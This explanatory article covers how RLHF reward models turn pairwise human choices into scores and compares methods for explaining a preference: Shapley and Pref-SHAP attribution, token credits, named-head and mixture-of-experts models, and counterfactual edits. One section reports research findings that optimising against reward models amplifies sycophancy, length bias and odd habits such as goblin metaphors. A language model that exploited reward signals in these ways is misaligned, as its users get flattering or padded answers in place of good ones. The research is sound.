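# What a reward model compares when it prefers one response to another

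## Reward models, pairwise comparisons and what there is to explain

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the response's score. Developers train it on records of which of two responses people chose, so that it gives higher scores to the kind of response people choose. They then use the scores to train a language model, the network that writes the responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is useful when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. For example, a program can check whether a sum is correct, but there is no comparable test for whether a story is engaging.

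A reward model "prefers" response A to response B when it gives A a higher score. The two scores show the direction and size of the preference, but not which difference between the responses produced it. Researchers disagree about what would count as identifying that difference.

### How a reward model is made

A reward model's training data consists of comparisons. One or two language models write two responses to a prompt x, and an annotator picks the better one. Researchers record the choice as a preference label, written as a triple (x, y+, y−), where y+ is the chosen response and y− the rejected one. The annotator is often a person, but developers also use a carefully prompted language model, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes.

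Much of the detail in people's judgements can be lost when they are reduced to the triple. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". The team kept the three judgements that agreed most, discarded the pair if even those lay more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only its direction. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta used the strength in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

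The network starts out as an ordinary language model, which ends in a layer that converts its internal state into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Engineers replace that layer with a linear head, a set of weights that converts the internal state at the last token into one number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used this method at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) to train models that summarise Reddit posts, and it has changed little since. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model with 72 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the largest in the 2020 paper. It has the same kind of head and was trained in a single pass through its data.

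Scores still need a connection to choices. The usual one is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item i a positive strength pᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If each strength is written as e raised to a score, p = e^r, the formula becomes

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

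The function σ is the logistic function. It turns a difference of zero into a probability of one half and a large positive difference into a probability near one. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−))

over all the triples. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls this logistic regression on reward differences.

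In an invented example, the prompt asks how long to boil an egg. Response A is long and has headings, while response B is one plain sentence. Both are correct. The reward model scores A at 2.4 and B at 1.1. The score gap is 1.3, so the predicted chance that an annotator chooses A is σ(1.3), about 0.79. If the annotator chooses A, the loss on this pair is about 0.24 and training widens the gap slightly. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is about 1.54 and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction, more than three times as strongly.

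The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, 2.4 and 1.1. Adding ten to both leaves the gap, the probability and the loss unchanged. More generally, Zhao proves that any amount that depends only on the prompt can be added to the scores without changing a predicted preference. Training therefore supervises only differences between scores for the same prompt. Developers set the zero point by hand, as Stiennon and colleagues did when they shifted the scores after training so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. The egg answer's score of 2.4 therefore does not measure its quality by itself. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, see this as an obstacle to explaining reward models, because traditional methods for explaining a network's output usually require an output that is meaningful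 by itself.

Reward models predict human choices fairly well but far from perfectly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that its annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Its reward models predicted the choices of the annotators who had supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other annotators with 69.6%. More than a quarter of individual choices thus went against the model's ranking, so an explanation of a score gap explains at best a tendency among annotators, some of whom will have chosen the other response.

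### Scoring alone and reading side by side

A scalar reward model of this kind scores each response separately. A's score of 2.4 depends only on the prompt and on A, so it would be the same if B were a different response. The comparison is made afterwards by subtracting one score from the other.

A pairwise judge reads the prompt and both responses together and names the better one. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, defines a pointwise model as a function from a prompt and one response to a number, and a pairwise model as a function from a prompt and two responses to one of the two. The judge is often a general-purpose language model working from written instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints one widely used set, under which the judge must give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie, and must ignore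 the length of the responses and their order.

Order matters because a judge may favour whichever response comes first. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for generated images, points out that accuracy averaged over both orders hides this problem, since every inconsistent pair counts as half right. A scalar model cannot be inconsistent in this way, because swapping the responses only changes the sign of the difference between their scores. It also needs only 16 readings to score 16 responses, whereas comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 in both orders.

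Seeing both responses does seem to help, though. *MENLO* (2025) tested language models as graders of text in 47 languages. Graders that scored two responses together matched human preferences more often than graders that saw one response at a time, with gains of up to 18%. The graders that saw one at a time had a detailed five-point rubric, and the advantage held even when they also had three worked examples.

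That result matters for explanation as well as for accuracy. A scalar model scores each response separately, so explaining why A scored 2.4 and why B scored 1.1 also explains the gap. A judge's preference may not divide into separate explanations for A and B, because the weight it gives to A's headings can depend on B having none.

### The network, the labels and the reasons

The question "why did A win?" can be about the trained network, the preference labels or the annotators' reasons, and a correct answer about one can be wrong about the others. The network has fixed weights, which turned the two texts into scores of 2.4 and 1.1. The preference labels are recorded choices in which some kinds of response won more often than others. The annotators' reasons are whatever led a particular person to pick A.

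The network's preferences differ from those in the labels because the network began as a language model with its own biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) discusses two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama model to variants of "Freedom". The team found a medium-sized difference in the same direction between the Gemma and Llama families across ten leading reward models and 54 such prompts. They also found it in the underlying language models before any preference training.

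One-word answers are an unusual test for a network trained on whole responses, but *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related effect on ordinary text. Reward models rank the outputs of their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do, and the difference persists when the comparison accounts for the source of the training data. Someone who studied only the labels would miss both effects.

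The same distinction also has a mathematical form. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the data and defines, for each pair of responses in it, the probability that one beats the other. These probabilities exist whether or not any underlying scores produce them. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the data gives the closest approximation to them that scores of this form allow, but that approximation may be poor.

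A reward model's preferences can also be more consistent than the human choices it learned from. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) searched for written grading criteria that a language-model judge could use to reproduce a set of preferences. Criteria learned from a reward model's preferences reached about 76% accuracy on held-out data, against about 64% for criteria learned from the users' raw labels. They suggest this is probably because the reward model smooths over noise in human choices. If so, a short list of criteria can describe the reward model's preferences fairly well but describe the users' preferences less accurately.

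A preference label does not include the annotator's reason for choosing a response. Zhao gives the example of a medical question where the chosen answer is cautious and the rejected one is shorter but omits an important caveat. The label does not show how much the annotator valued caution or brevity. In the egg example, one annotator might pick A because the headings look helpful, and another because the length suggests care. Both choices produce the same triple and have the same effect on training.

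Some projects collect more than the annotator's choice. Wang and colleagues asked every annotator for a justification of 10 to 50 words, which the standard loss does not use. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) adds estimates of where annotators look as they read. In one of its pairs, about flavourings for beef patties, an annotator's attention focused on a strange remark about mayonnaise being used as a weapon, and that annotator chose the response containing it. The remark may be why the annotator chose that response, or it may have drawn attention without affecting the choice.

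### Why the answer matters

Training a language model to raise a score amplifies whatever goes with a high score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show this for the standard objective, which combines reward with a penalty for departing from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales the results to sum to one, where r is the response's reward and β is the weight on reward relative to the penalty. Suppose a language model answers the egg question with A half the time and with B the other half. Training raises its rate of A to 79% at β = 1 and to 98% at β = 3.

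Their theorem covers any behaviour g that a response may show:

average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance over the original model's responses and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the same responses. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive. It need not be what caused the high scores. If long answers tend to have headings and the reward model responds only to length, headings will spread too.

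Stiennon and colleagues had already found that summaries improved under light training against the score but got worse under heavy training, until higher scores went with summaries that people liked less. Their reward model with 6.7 billion parameters also favoured longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

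*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a stranger case, in which the company's models had begun to use goblins and gremlins frequently in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the signal tended to score answers containing those words above other answers to the same problem. The habit also spread to responses written without that personality. The signal may not have been a network trained on pairwise choices, but the episode shows that a reward can favour something for a long time before anyone notices.

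### Six views and four disputes

Researchers have tried six ways of explaining why A beats B. The first is to divide the gap of 1.3 into amounts credited to length, headings and other features of the responses. The second is to rewrite one response, for instance by removing A's headings, and see whether the preference flips (which Jiang and colleagues call a counterfactual) or stays the same (a semifactual). The third is to estimate how much headings change the score on average across many responses, with everything else held fixed. The fourth is to look inside the network for features that differ between A and B. The fifth applies when a pairwise judge made the comparison, since its written reasons can be used as the explanation. The sixth is to look for patterns in the preference labels themselves, without examining the network.

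Four disputes recur throughout this work. The first is whether pairwise data contain enough information to fix the quantities that an explanation reports. The second is whether preferences lie on a single scale, since people can favour A over B, B over C and C over A. The third is whether a single weight can describe the effect of a feature such as headings, which may count for more in a guide to filing taxes than in an answer about eggs. The fourth is how to test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually determined the score.

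## Dividing the score gap among features of the responses

One way to explain a preference is to treat the score gap, 1.3 in the egg example, as a sum and state how much each difference between the responses contributed to it.

The case for this view rests on what people use explanations for. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) imagine a high score that is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. A developer who saw those shares could tell that the reward model favours length too much, and could adjust it until only helpfulness counts. A list of the two factors without their sizes would not reveal the problem.

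Adding contributions also suits the Bradley–Terry model, in which the score gap is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator chooses A. A gap of 1.3 means odds of about 3.7 to 1. If length accounts for 0.75 of the gap, it multiplies the odds by about 2.1, and the other contributions together multiply them by about 1.7. The arbitrary zero point of the scores cancels out of the gap. If the contributions add up to the whole gap, none of it is left to attribute to other causes.

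### Shapley values

The score gap is hard to divide because features rarely affect the score separately. Suppose the reward model scores B's text at 1.1, a longer version at 1.5, a version with headings at 1.3, and a version with both at 2.4, which is also A's score. Extra length then adds 0.4 if B has no headings and 1.1 if it already has them.

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley solved the equivalent problem for players who must divide the proceeds of a joint venture. His rule adds the players one at a time, records how much each one raises the total, and averages over every possible order. For a feature j among d features, this gives

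φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × ( v(S with j) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j, and v(S) is the score of the text that has the features in S. The fraction in square brackets is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With two features there are only two orders, so each counts for half:

length: ½ (1.5 − 1.1) + ½ (2.4 − 1.3) = 0.75

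headings: ½ (1.3 − 1.1) + ½ (2.4 − 1.5) = 0.55

The two shares add up to 1.3. Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, a feature that never changes the score gap gets nothing, features with identical effects get identical shares, and when two games are added together, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

These conditions divide joint effects by convention, because the scores do not determine how to divide them. Length alone adds 0.4 and headings alone add 0.2. The remaining 0.7 appears only when both are present, perhaps because headings help only when there is enough text to organise. Shapley's rule gives half of that 0.7 to each feature, since neither produces any of it without the other. Length therefore gets 0.75 and headings get 0.55, but nothing in the network corresponds to the two halves. An analyst could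 instead split the 0.7 in proportion to the separate effects, which would give length 0.87 and headings 0.43, or report it as a third item. Removing A's headings would lower its score by 0.9, so the 0.55 does not measure the effect of removing them.

The shares also depend on a reference text. The calculation above started from B, but analysts often explain each response's score against a common reference and then subtract. Using the same four scores, this gives:

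| Reference text | Share of length | Share of headings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no headings (B itself) | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.3 |
| Long, no headings | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Short, with headings | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

A differs from a long text without headings only in its headings, which raise its score by 0.9, and B differs from that text only in its length, which lowers its score by 0.4. Headings now account for more of the score gap than length does, although the network, the responses and their scores have not changed.

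Most software uses a whole distribution of reference values, and *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (Hu, Chau and colleagues, 2022) describes a long debate over which distribution to use. Some researchers replace a removed feature with values drawn from all the data. Others draw only values that occur together with the remaining features, so that the network doesn't have to score combinations that never occur in practice. With the second method, if long answers usually have headings, headings can receive a share even if the network ignores them, because a response with headings is probably long.

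### Pref-SHAP: removing a feature from both items

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is the standard way to apply Shapley values to machine learning. It treats features as players and the model's output as the payoff. Hu and colleagues extended it to comparisons in a method called Pref-SHAP.

The first step is to fit a function g(a, b) that takes two items and returns how strongly a is preferred to b. Its sign must change when the items are swapped, so g(a, b) = −g(b, a). A scalar reward model is a special case in which g(a, b) is the difference between the two items' scores.

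The obvious way to apply SHAP to g is to join the two items' features into one list, so ten features per item become twenty. SHAP then returns separate values for A's headings and B's. These values are hard to interpret because SHAP computes the one for A's headings by removing that feature from A while leaving it in place for B. The number of feature sets to consider also rises from about a thousand to about a million. Hu and colleagues tried this method on artificial data in which the order of the two items was arbitrary. One feature received very different average values in the first and second positions, and averaging the two values did not rank the features sensibly.

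Pref-SHAP treats "headings" as a single player that belongs to both items. To find the value of a set S of features, it keeps the actual values of those features in both items. It replaces all the other features in both items with random draws from the data, chosen to fit the features it kept, and averages g over many draws:

v(S) = average of g( a's features in S + random rest, b's features in S + random rest ).

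Shapley's formula then gives one share per feature. When S is empty, both items are random draws from the same distribution, so the average preference is zero and the shares add up to g(a, b). Swapping the items reverses the sign of every share.

This procedure works even when no single order from best to worst accounts for all the preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no set of scores can reproduce the cycle. The function g can still return a positive number for each preference, and Pref-SHAP can divide each number among the features.

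Hu and colleagues compared g with a model that gives each item a single score. They measured accuracy by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rankability on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Data | Comparisons | AUC of g | AUC of single-score model | Rankability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 40,000 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Chameleon fights | 106 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Pokémon battles | 60,000 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
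| Tennis matches | 95,359 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Fashion website | 85,144 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

g's advantage almost disappears on the website data, which are the most rankable. Only the artificial data have a known correct explanation. For those data, the team split 1,000 items into three groups and had a different feature decide the contests between each pair of groups. Pref-SHAP identified the deciding feature, but Shapley values for the single-score model did not.

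The other results are harder to check. For Pokémon, Pref-SHAP found that speed matters as well as type, which fits a strategy players already use. For chameleons, it found that males with longer jaws tend to lose, which an earlier study of the same fights had not reported. That pattern held across six splits of the data, but the data covered only 106 fights, described by 26 features. Pref-SHAP also suggested that the tennis player Novak Djokovic is unusually vulnerable to shorter opponents, but the underlying model can barely predict who wins a match (its AUC is 0.58).

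For a scalar reward model, Pref-SHAP gives the same shares as explaining each response's score separately and subtracting, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. The method is useful for pairwise judges, whose preferences need not come from separate scores, and for sets of preference labels that contain cycles. In either case, someone must first describe every response by a table of features. Such a table exists for the chameleons but not for the egg recipes.

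### Crediting individual words

Words are features that every response already has. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, applied SHAP to the tokens of a response, along with an older method called LIME. Both methods mask different sets of tokens, obtain the reward model's score for each masked text, and fit a simple formula to the results:

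score ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ,

where zᵢ is 1 if token i is present and 0 if it is masked. The number φᵢ is the credit for token i. LIME and SHAP differ mainly in how much weight the fit gives to each masked text. Koo and colleagues treat the credits as noisy estimates, and use them to spread a response's reward over its tokens during training.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the change in reward when a "null" token with no content replaces it. Measuring this directly takes one run of the reward model per token. A faster method uses gradients to approximate the influence of all tokens at once. For each token, it takes the dot product of the difference between the token's embedding and the null token's embedding with the gradient of the reward with respect to the token's embedding. *Grad2Reward*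 (2026) describes a similar calculation for a language-model judge, based on the probability of the token that expresses its decision.

The choice of null token matters, just as the choice of reference text does. Wu and colleagues used their credits to train a mathematics model and measured its average accuracy on seven benchmarks. Accuracy was 53.8% when the null token was the one that normally pads short inputs, 52.5% with the average of all embeddings, 51.4% with a vector of zeros and 50.3% with the token that marks the end of a turn. Giving every token in a reasoning step the same reward produced 50.6%, slightly better than the worst null token. Training also went better when the team used only the size of each token's influence and ignored whether it had raised or lowered the reward, so credits can be useful for training without explaining the score well.

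Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, used SHAP and LIME to explain preferences on a public dataset of conversations. In one pair, a user writes about feeling better when drunk. The chosen response suggests deep breaths or mindfulness instead of alcohol, while in the rejected one the assistant is glad the user is enjoying the drinking. In the chosen response, SHAP gave the most credit to "alcohol" (+0.72), while LIME gave the most to "calm". In the rejected response, SHAP gave negative credit to "drink" and "enjoying", but LIME gave both small positive weights.

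Oprea and Bâra conclude that the model responds to how a response frames alcohol, not to the keyword. That is plausible, since "alcohol" had a weight of only +0.14 in the rejected response. But the word, which is the largest item in the explanation, appears in both responses. The responses differ in the surrounding sentences, and the method has attributed the effect of those sentences to the word. The responses in their second pair each suggest an unkind prank to play on a schoolmate, and LIME gave negative weights to the leading words of both. The most negative weight, for "gullible", was in the response that the model preferred.

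Word credits are least informative when the deciding difference is an omission. In Zhao's medical example, the rejected answer leaves out an important caveat, and a missing sentence has no words to receive negative credit. The caveat's words may earn credit in the chosen answer, but only a reader who compares the two texts will notice that the other answer lacks them. Qualities of the whole response, such as the order of its steps, cause a similar problem. "Boil the egg, then cool it" and "cool the egg, then boil it" contain the same words, so any gap between their scores comes from the order, but SHAP would still divide that gap among the words.

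Oprea and Bâra's other experiment shows how much a preference can depend on combinations of features, even when the features are broader than words. They gave reward models four extra measurements of each response: its length, its toxicity, whether it refused the request, and how similar its meaning was to the prompt's. Adding all four raised the best model's AUC from 0.74 to 0.84, but no single measurement raised it above 0.80. Individually, the measurements barely distinguished chosen from rejected responses. For example, chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and about 72–73% of each group counted as refusals.

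### Scores built from named parts

Another approach is to build a reward model whose score is a sum from the start. The best-known example is ArmoRM, by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, which has 19 output heads with names such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The team trained the heads on datasets in which annotators rated responses for each quality separately. A small network called a gating layer uses the prompt to assign each head a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to one, and the final score is the weighted sum of the heads' scores. The gating layer can give safety more weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer than when it asks for help with algebra.

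Because the gating layer reads only the prompt, the weights are the same for both responses. The score gap is therefore exactly

Σ (weight of head i for this prompt) × (head i's score for A − head i's score for B).

Suppose that for the egg prompt helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 and clarity 0.4, and that A leads B by 1.5 on helpfulness and by 1.0 on clarity. Helpfulness then contributes 0.9 to the score gap and clarity 0.4. This division needs no masked texts, and there is no interaction between heads to split. ArmoRM was also more accurate on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, scoring 89.0 against 83.6 for the ordinary reward model its developers built it from.

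Shares that add up exactly to a score can still be misleading about what causes it. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, divided the scores of ArmoRM and another reward model, Skywork, among 64 internal components of each network. Skywork's division is exact too, since the model's last step is a weighted sum. Nadaf then replaced each component's activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected one and measured the change in score. The rank correlation between shares and effects, which would be close to 1 if larger shares went with larger effects, averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork pair, replacing the component with the largest share (5.6) had almost no effect, whereas replacing one in the first layer changed the score by 30.3. Nadaf tested only three pairs per model, but the result fits how these networks work, since every later layer depends on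 the first. Impossibility theorems about attribution set related limits on what can be learned from shares that add up to the full score.

### Experts without names

Training ArmoRM requires ratings for every named quality, which are expensive to collect. Mixture-of-experts reward models are designed to learn the parts of the score from ordinary preference labels instead. They consist of several scoring heads, called experts, and a router that weights each expert's score based on the prompt. The experts are unnamed, so researchers try to describe each one after training.

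In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) found that under ordinary training the router spread its weight almost evenly across the experts, and the experts gave similar judgements. They added three terms to the training objective, which push the router to use few experts on each prompt, to use all of them over many prompts, and push the experts' judgements to be uncorrelated. They tested this on Reddit questions in four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. Of the 50 prompts on which the router gave each expert the most weight, 84.8% belonged to one category, compared with 60.8% under ordinary training. The added terms lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 70.2%.

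A label such as "cooking" describes the questions that an expert receives. It does not explain why the expert prefers one answer about eggs to another. In a later paper, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, proposed a method called Contribution-Contrast to fill this gap. For each expert k and each pair of responses, it calculates

contribution contrast = (router's weight on expert k) × |expert k's score for A − its score for B|.

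Suppose a cooking expert has a weight of 0.75 on the egg prompt but scores A only 0.4 points higher than B. A second expert, which rewards well-organised answers, has a weight of 0.25 and scores A 4 points higher. The cooking expert contributes 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 to the gap and the second expert contributes 0.25 × 4 = 1.0, so ranking the experts by routing weight would wrongly put the cooking expert first.

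The team trained 20 experts on top of a fixed reward model. Using a method called Contribution-Contrast, they took the ten pairs with the largest contribution contrasts for each expert and asked a language model to describe the pattern. It described one expert trained on Reddit data as "Legal advice questions answered with statute citations and actionable steps". The earlier method, based on routing weights, gave descriptions that cover only the question, such as a request for baking advice. On held-out Reddit pairs, the new descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the experts' actual contributions, compared with 0.34 for the earlier method. Five people who rated the methods also preferred Contribution-Contrast for the coherence of its examples and the quality of its descriptions.

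To isolate the effect of how examples are chosen, the team applied three ways of ranking them to the same network:

| Examples ranked by | Expert agrees with whole model | Removing expert reverses preference | Expert agrees with human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing weight | 77.9% | 8.3% | 64.2% |
| Expert's score difference | 85.6% | 7.5% | 64.9% |
| Contribution contrast | 93.4% | 7.9% | 78.9% |

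The figures for agreement with the whole model need some caution because an expert that contributes a large part of a gap usually favors the response the whole model prefers, so ranking by contribution makes agreement likely. When the team trained a network without the three extra terms, agreement reached 99.8% because all the experts had become nearly identical. Removing an expert tests its influence more directly, and on that test routing weights did slightly better than Contribution-Contrast. In all three cases, more than 90% of preferences stayed the same after the removal.

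### Whether a named part explains anything

A critic can object that a named head is itself unexplained. If A beats B because the helpfulness head scored A 1.5 higher, we still don't know why the head scored A higher. The head is a set of weights on the internal state of the same opaque network. Its name comes from the ratings used to train it, and those ratings may have reflected something other than helpfulness.

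There is evidence that ArmoRM's heads overlap in what they measure. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of them were highly correlated with verbosity, so the "helpfulness" score partly measured length. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head until the correlation disappeared on a reference dataset, but it may remain for particular kinds of prompt. The heads may also share a more general sense of quality. The theory in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) assumes that better responses tend to score higher on many attributes at once. If so, a share of the score gap credited to correctness may belong equally to coherence. The experts in *Beyond Routing Weights* overlapped more obviously. On one dataset, three of the 20 received the same description, about following the requested format exactly.

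The reply is that every explanation stops somewhere, and that several named numbers are easier to check than one unnamed total. Researchers can compare a helpfulness head's scores with people's ratings, including on long, unhelpful answers. They can also change a head's weight and see whether preferences shift in the way its name implies. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* reports that changing the router's weights shifted preferences predictably. The reply therefore holds for a head that has passed such checks. Without them, the statement that A won by 0.9 on helpfulness is accurate about the network's arithmetic but may be wrong about what the network rewarded.

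## Editing one response until the preference changes

To explain the score gap in the egg example, we had to split 0.7 points between length and headings, which produce those points only together. Another kind of explanation avoids that step by identifying a change to one response that would have reversed the preference. If A would have lost with a wrong boiling time, then the correct time is part of why it won, and we don't have to decide how many points it contributed.

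### The case for naming a change

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argues for explaining automated decisions about people by describing what change would have led to a different decision. In its example, an applicant who earns £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant can use this to understand the decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without knowing how the model works. The idea draws on the "sensitivity" condition from philosophical work on knowledge, which requires that a person would not have held a belief if it were false. In the paper's version, a fact explains a model's output if the output would have been different without that fact.

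This approach suits reward models because it relies on which response scores higher, which is clear even though a score of 2.4 means little by itself. Anyone who can run the reward model can check the explanation by scoring the edited text. The original response serves as the reference, so the check needs no separate reference text. Multiplying every score by ten wouldn't change the result, so the approach can also compare reward models whose scores are on different scales.

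### Edits that flip the preference and edits that don't

Suppose the reward model prefers response A to response B, and A′ is an edited version of A. A′ is a counterfactual if the edit flips the preference, so that r(x, A′) < r(x, B), and a semifactual if A′ still beats B. Likewise, an edited version of B, B′, is a counterfactual if it beats A and a semifactual if it still loses.

The table applies this to the egg example, using the scores from the previous section. It also assumes that a wrong boiling time would lower A's score to 0.6.

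| Edit | Score of A | Score of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1.1 | A wins by 1.3 |
| Shorten A | 1.3 | 1.1 | A wins by 0.2 |
| Lengthen B | 2.4 | 1.5 | A wins by 0.9 |
| Remove A's headings | 1.5 | 1.1 | A wins by 0.4 |
| Add headings to B | 2.4 | 1.3 | A wins by 1.1 |
| Put a wrong boiling time in A | 0.6 | 1.1 | B wins by 0.5 |

Every edit moves a score, but only the last one flips the preference. Shortening A and lengthening B both produce semifactuals.

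Semifactuals are statements of the form "even if A had been short, it would still have won". Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, describe an experiment in which people were told about Philip, who has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. People judged his choice of dessert to be more of a cause if they considered that he would have been fine without the sundae, and less of one if they considered that he would have reacted even if he had chosen the banana split.

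That effect can mislead a reader into concluding that length hardly mattered. A would still have won if it had been short, but shortening it removed 1.1 points of its 1.3-point lead. Aryal and Keane say the unchanged outcome of a good semifactual should not depend on subtle interactions with other features. The egg example fails this condition because the short version of A keeps its lead only while it has headings.

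The one counterfactual in the table has a different weakness. A would have lost if it had given the wrong boiling time, but B also gives the right time. Correctness therefore helps explain why A scored well, but not why it scored higher than B.

### Fifteen attributes and the preference flip rate

Jiang and colleagues generate such edits automatically for 15 fixed attributes, such as correctness, clarity and informativeness. For each attribute, a language model identifies the relevant words in a response, then rewrites the response with a focus on those words to make the winner worse or the loser better. The reward model then scores each rewrite, which shows whether the preference flipped (a counterfactual) or stayed the same (a semifactual).

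The method was tested on three preference datasets and three small reward models. On two of the datasets, it found edits that reversed the preference for both responses in more than 68% of pairs, and on the third in more than 33%. Other ways of generating edits reached at most 26%. Because the method can try 15 attributes on each response, a high percentage shows that some edit usually reverses the preference, but not that any particular attribute matters.

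The preference flip rate for an attribute is the proportion of edits to that attribute, across many pairs, that reverse the reward model's preference. A high rate for correctness and a low one for clarity would suggest that the model is more sensitive to correctness. The rate also depends on how close the scores in each pair were before the edit. Shortening A lowers its score by 1.1 points without flipping the preference, but the same drop would flip any pair with a gap of 1.0.

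Edits that flip a preference can also distinguish reward models that appear to agree. Jiang and colleagues show a pair of responses for which two models prefer the same one for different reasons. Both models would have the same accuracy on that pair, but an edit that reverses one model's preference may not reverse the other's.

All of this depends on each edit changing only the attribute it is meant to change. Jiang and colleagues asked the rewriting model for a response that was better or worse overall, as well as different in the attribute. An edit labelled "clarity" may therefore flip the preference by damaging the response in some other way. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a correction for this problem.

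### Training a model to propose the changes

A fixed list cannot include a preference that nobody thought of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model, the explainer, to describe the relevant differences in its own words. The explainer receives a prompt, two responses and which one the reward model scored higher. It then writes short descriptions called mechanisms, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context."

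The explainer begins by imitating mechanisms that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote for 4,825 pairs. It then proposes several mechanisms for each of 4,000 pairs, and another language model tests each proposal with two edits. One edit adds the behaviour to the losing response L, and the other removes it from the winning response W. A mechanism m passes both tests if

r(x, L with m added) > r(x, L) and r(x, W with m removed) < r(x, W).

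In the last stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the explainer to favour mechanisms like those that passed over those that didn't. The trained explainer can then explain a new pair in a single step, without any edits.

He and colleagues tested the explainer on 300 new pairs, with three mechanisms for each. For the reward model FsfairX, 48.4% of the best explainer's mechanisms passed both tests, compared with 35.6% of those GPT-4o wrote directly and 21.1% of those from the fixed-attribute method. The best explainers for two other reward models, Skywork and RM-Mistral, reached 41.4% and 45.3%.

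The 21.1% figure is consistent with the 68% coverage that Jiang and colleagues reported. Their method tries all 15 attributes and looks for any that flips the preference. For the 21.1% figure, GPT-4o chose three of the attributes for each pair, and each one had to move the score in the right direction in both tests.

### What counts as passing

More than half of the trained explainer's mechanisms still failed at least one test, even though the tests are lenient. Any movement in the expected direction counts, even if the preference doesn't flip. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a user asks why waves are always on land. The winning answer scores 4.625 and ends by suggesting that the user specify a type of wave. Removing that suggestion lowers its score by 0.313 points. Adding a similar question to the losing answer raises its score from −4.156 to −1.688. The mechanism passes both tests,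 although removing the suggestion closes less than 4% of the original 8.8-point gap.

He and colleagues do not estimate how often mechanisms would pass by chance. If every edit pushed the score up or down at random, a quarter of mechanisms would pass both tests, half would pass one and a quarter would fail both. The reported pass rates for FsfairX imply the following split:

| Source of mechanisms | Passed both | Passed one | Failed both |
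|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes in score | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Fixed attributes | 21% | 14% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 18% | 46% |
| Explainer before DPO | 32% | 23% | 45% |
| Explainer after DPO | 48% | 27% | 25% |

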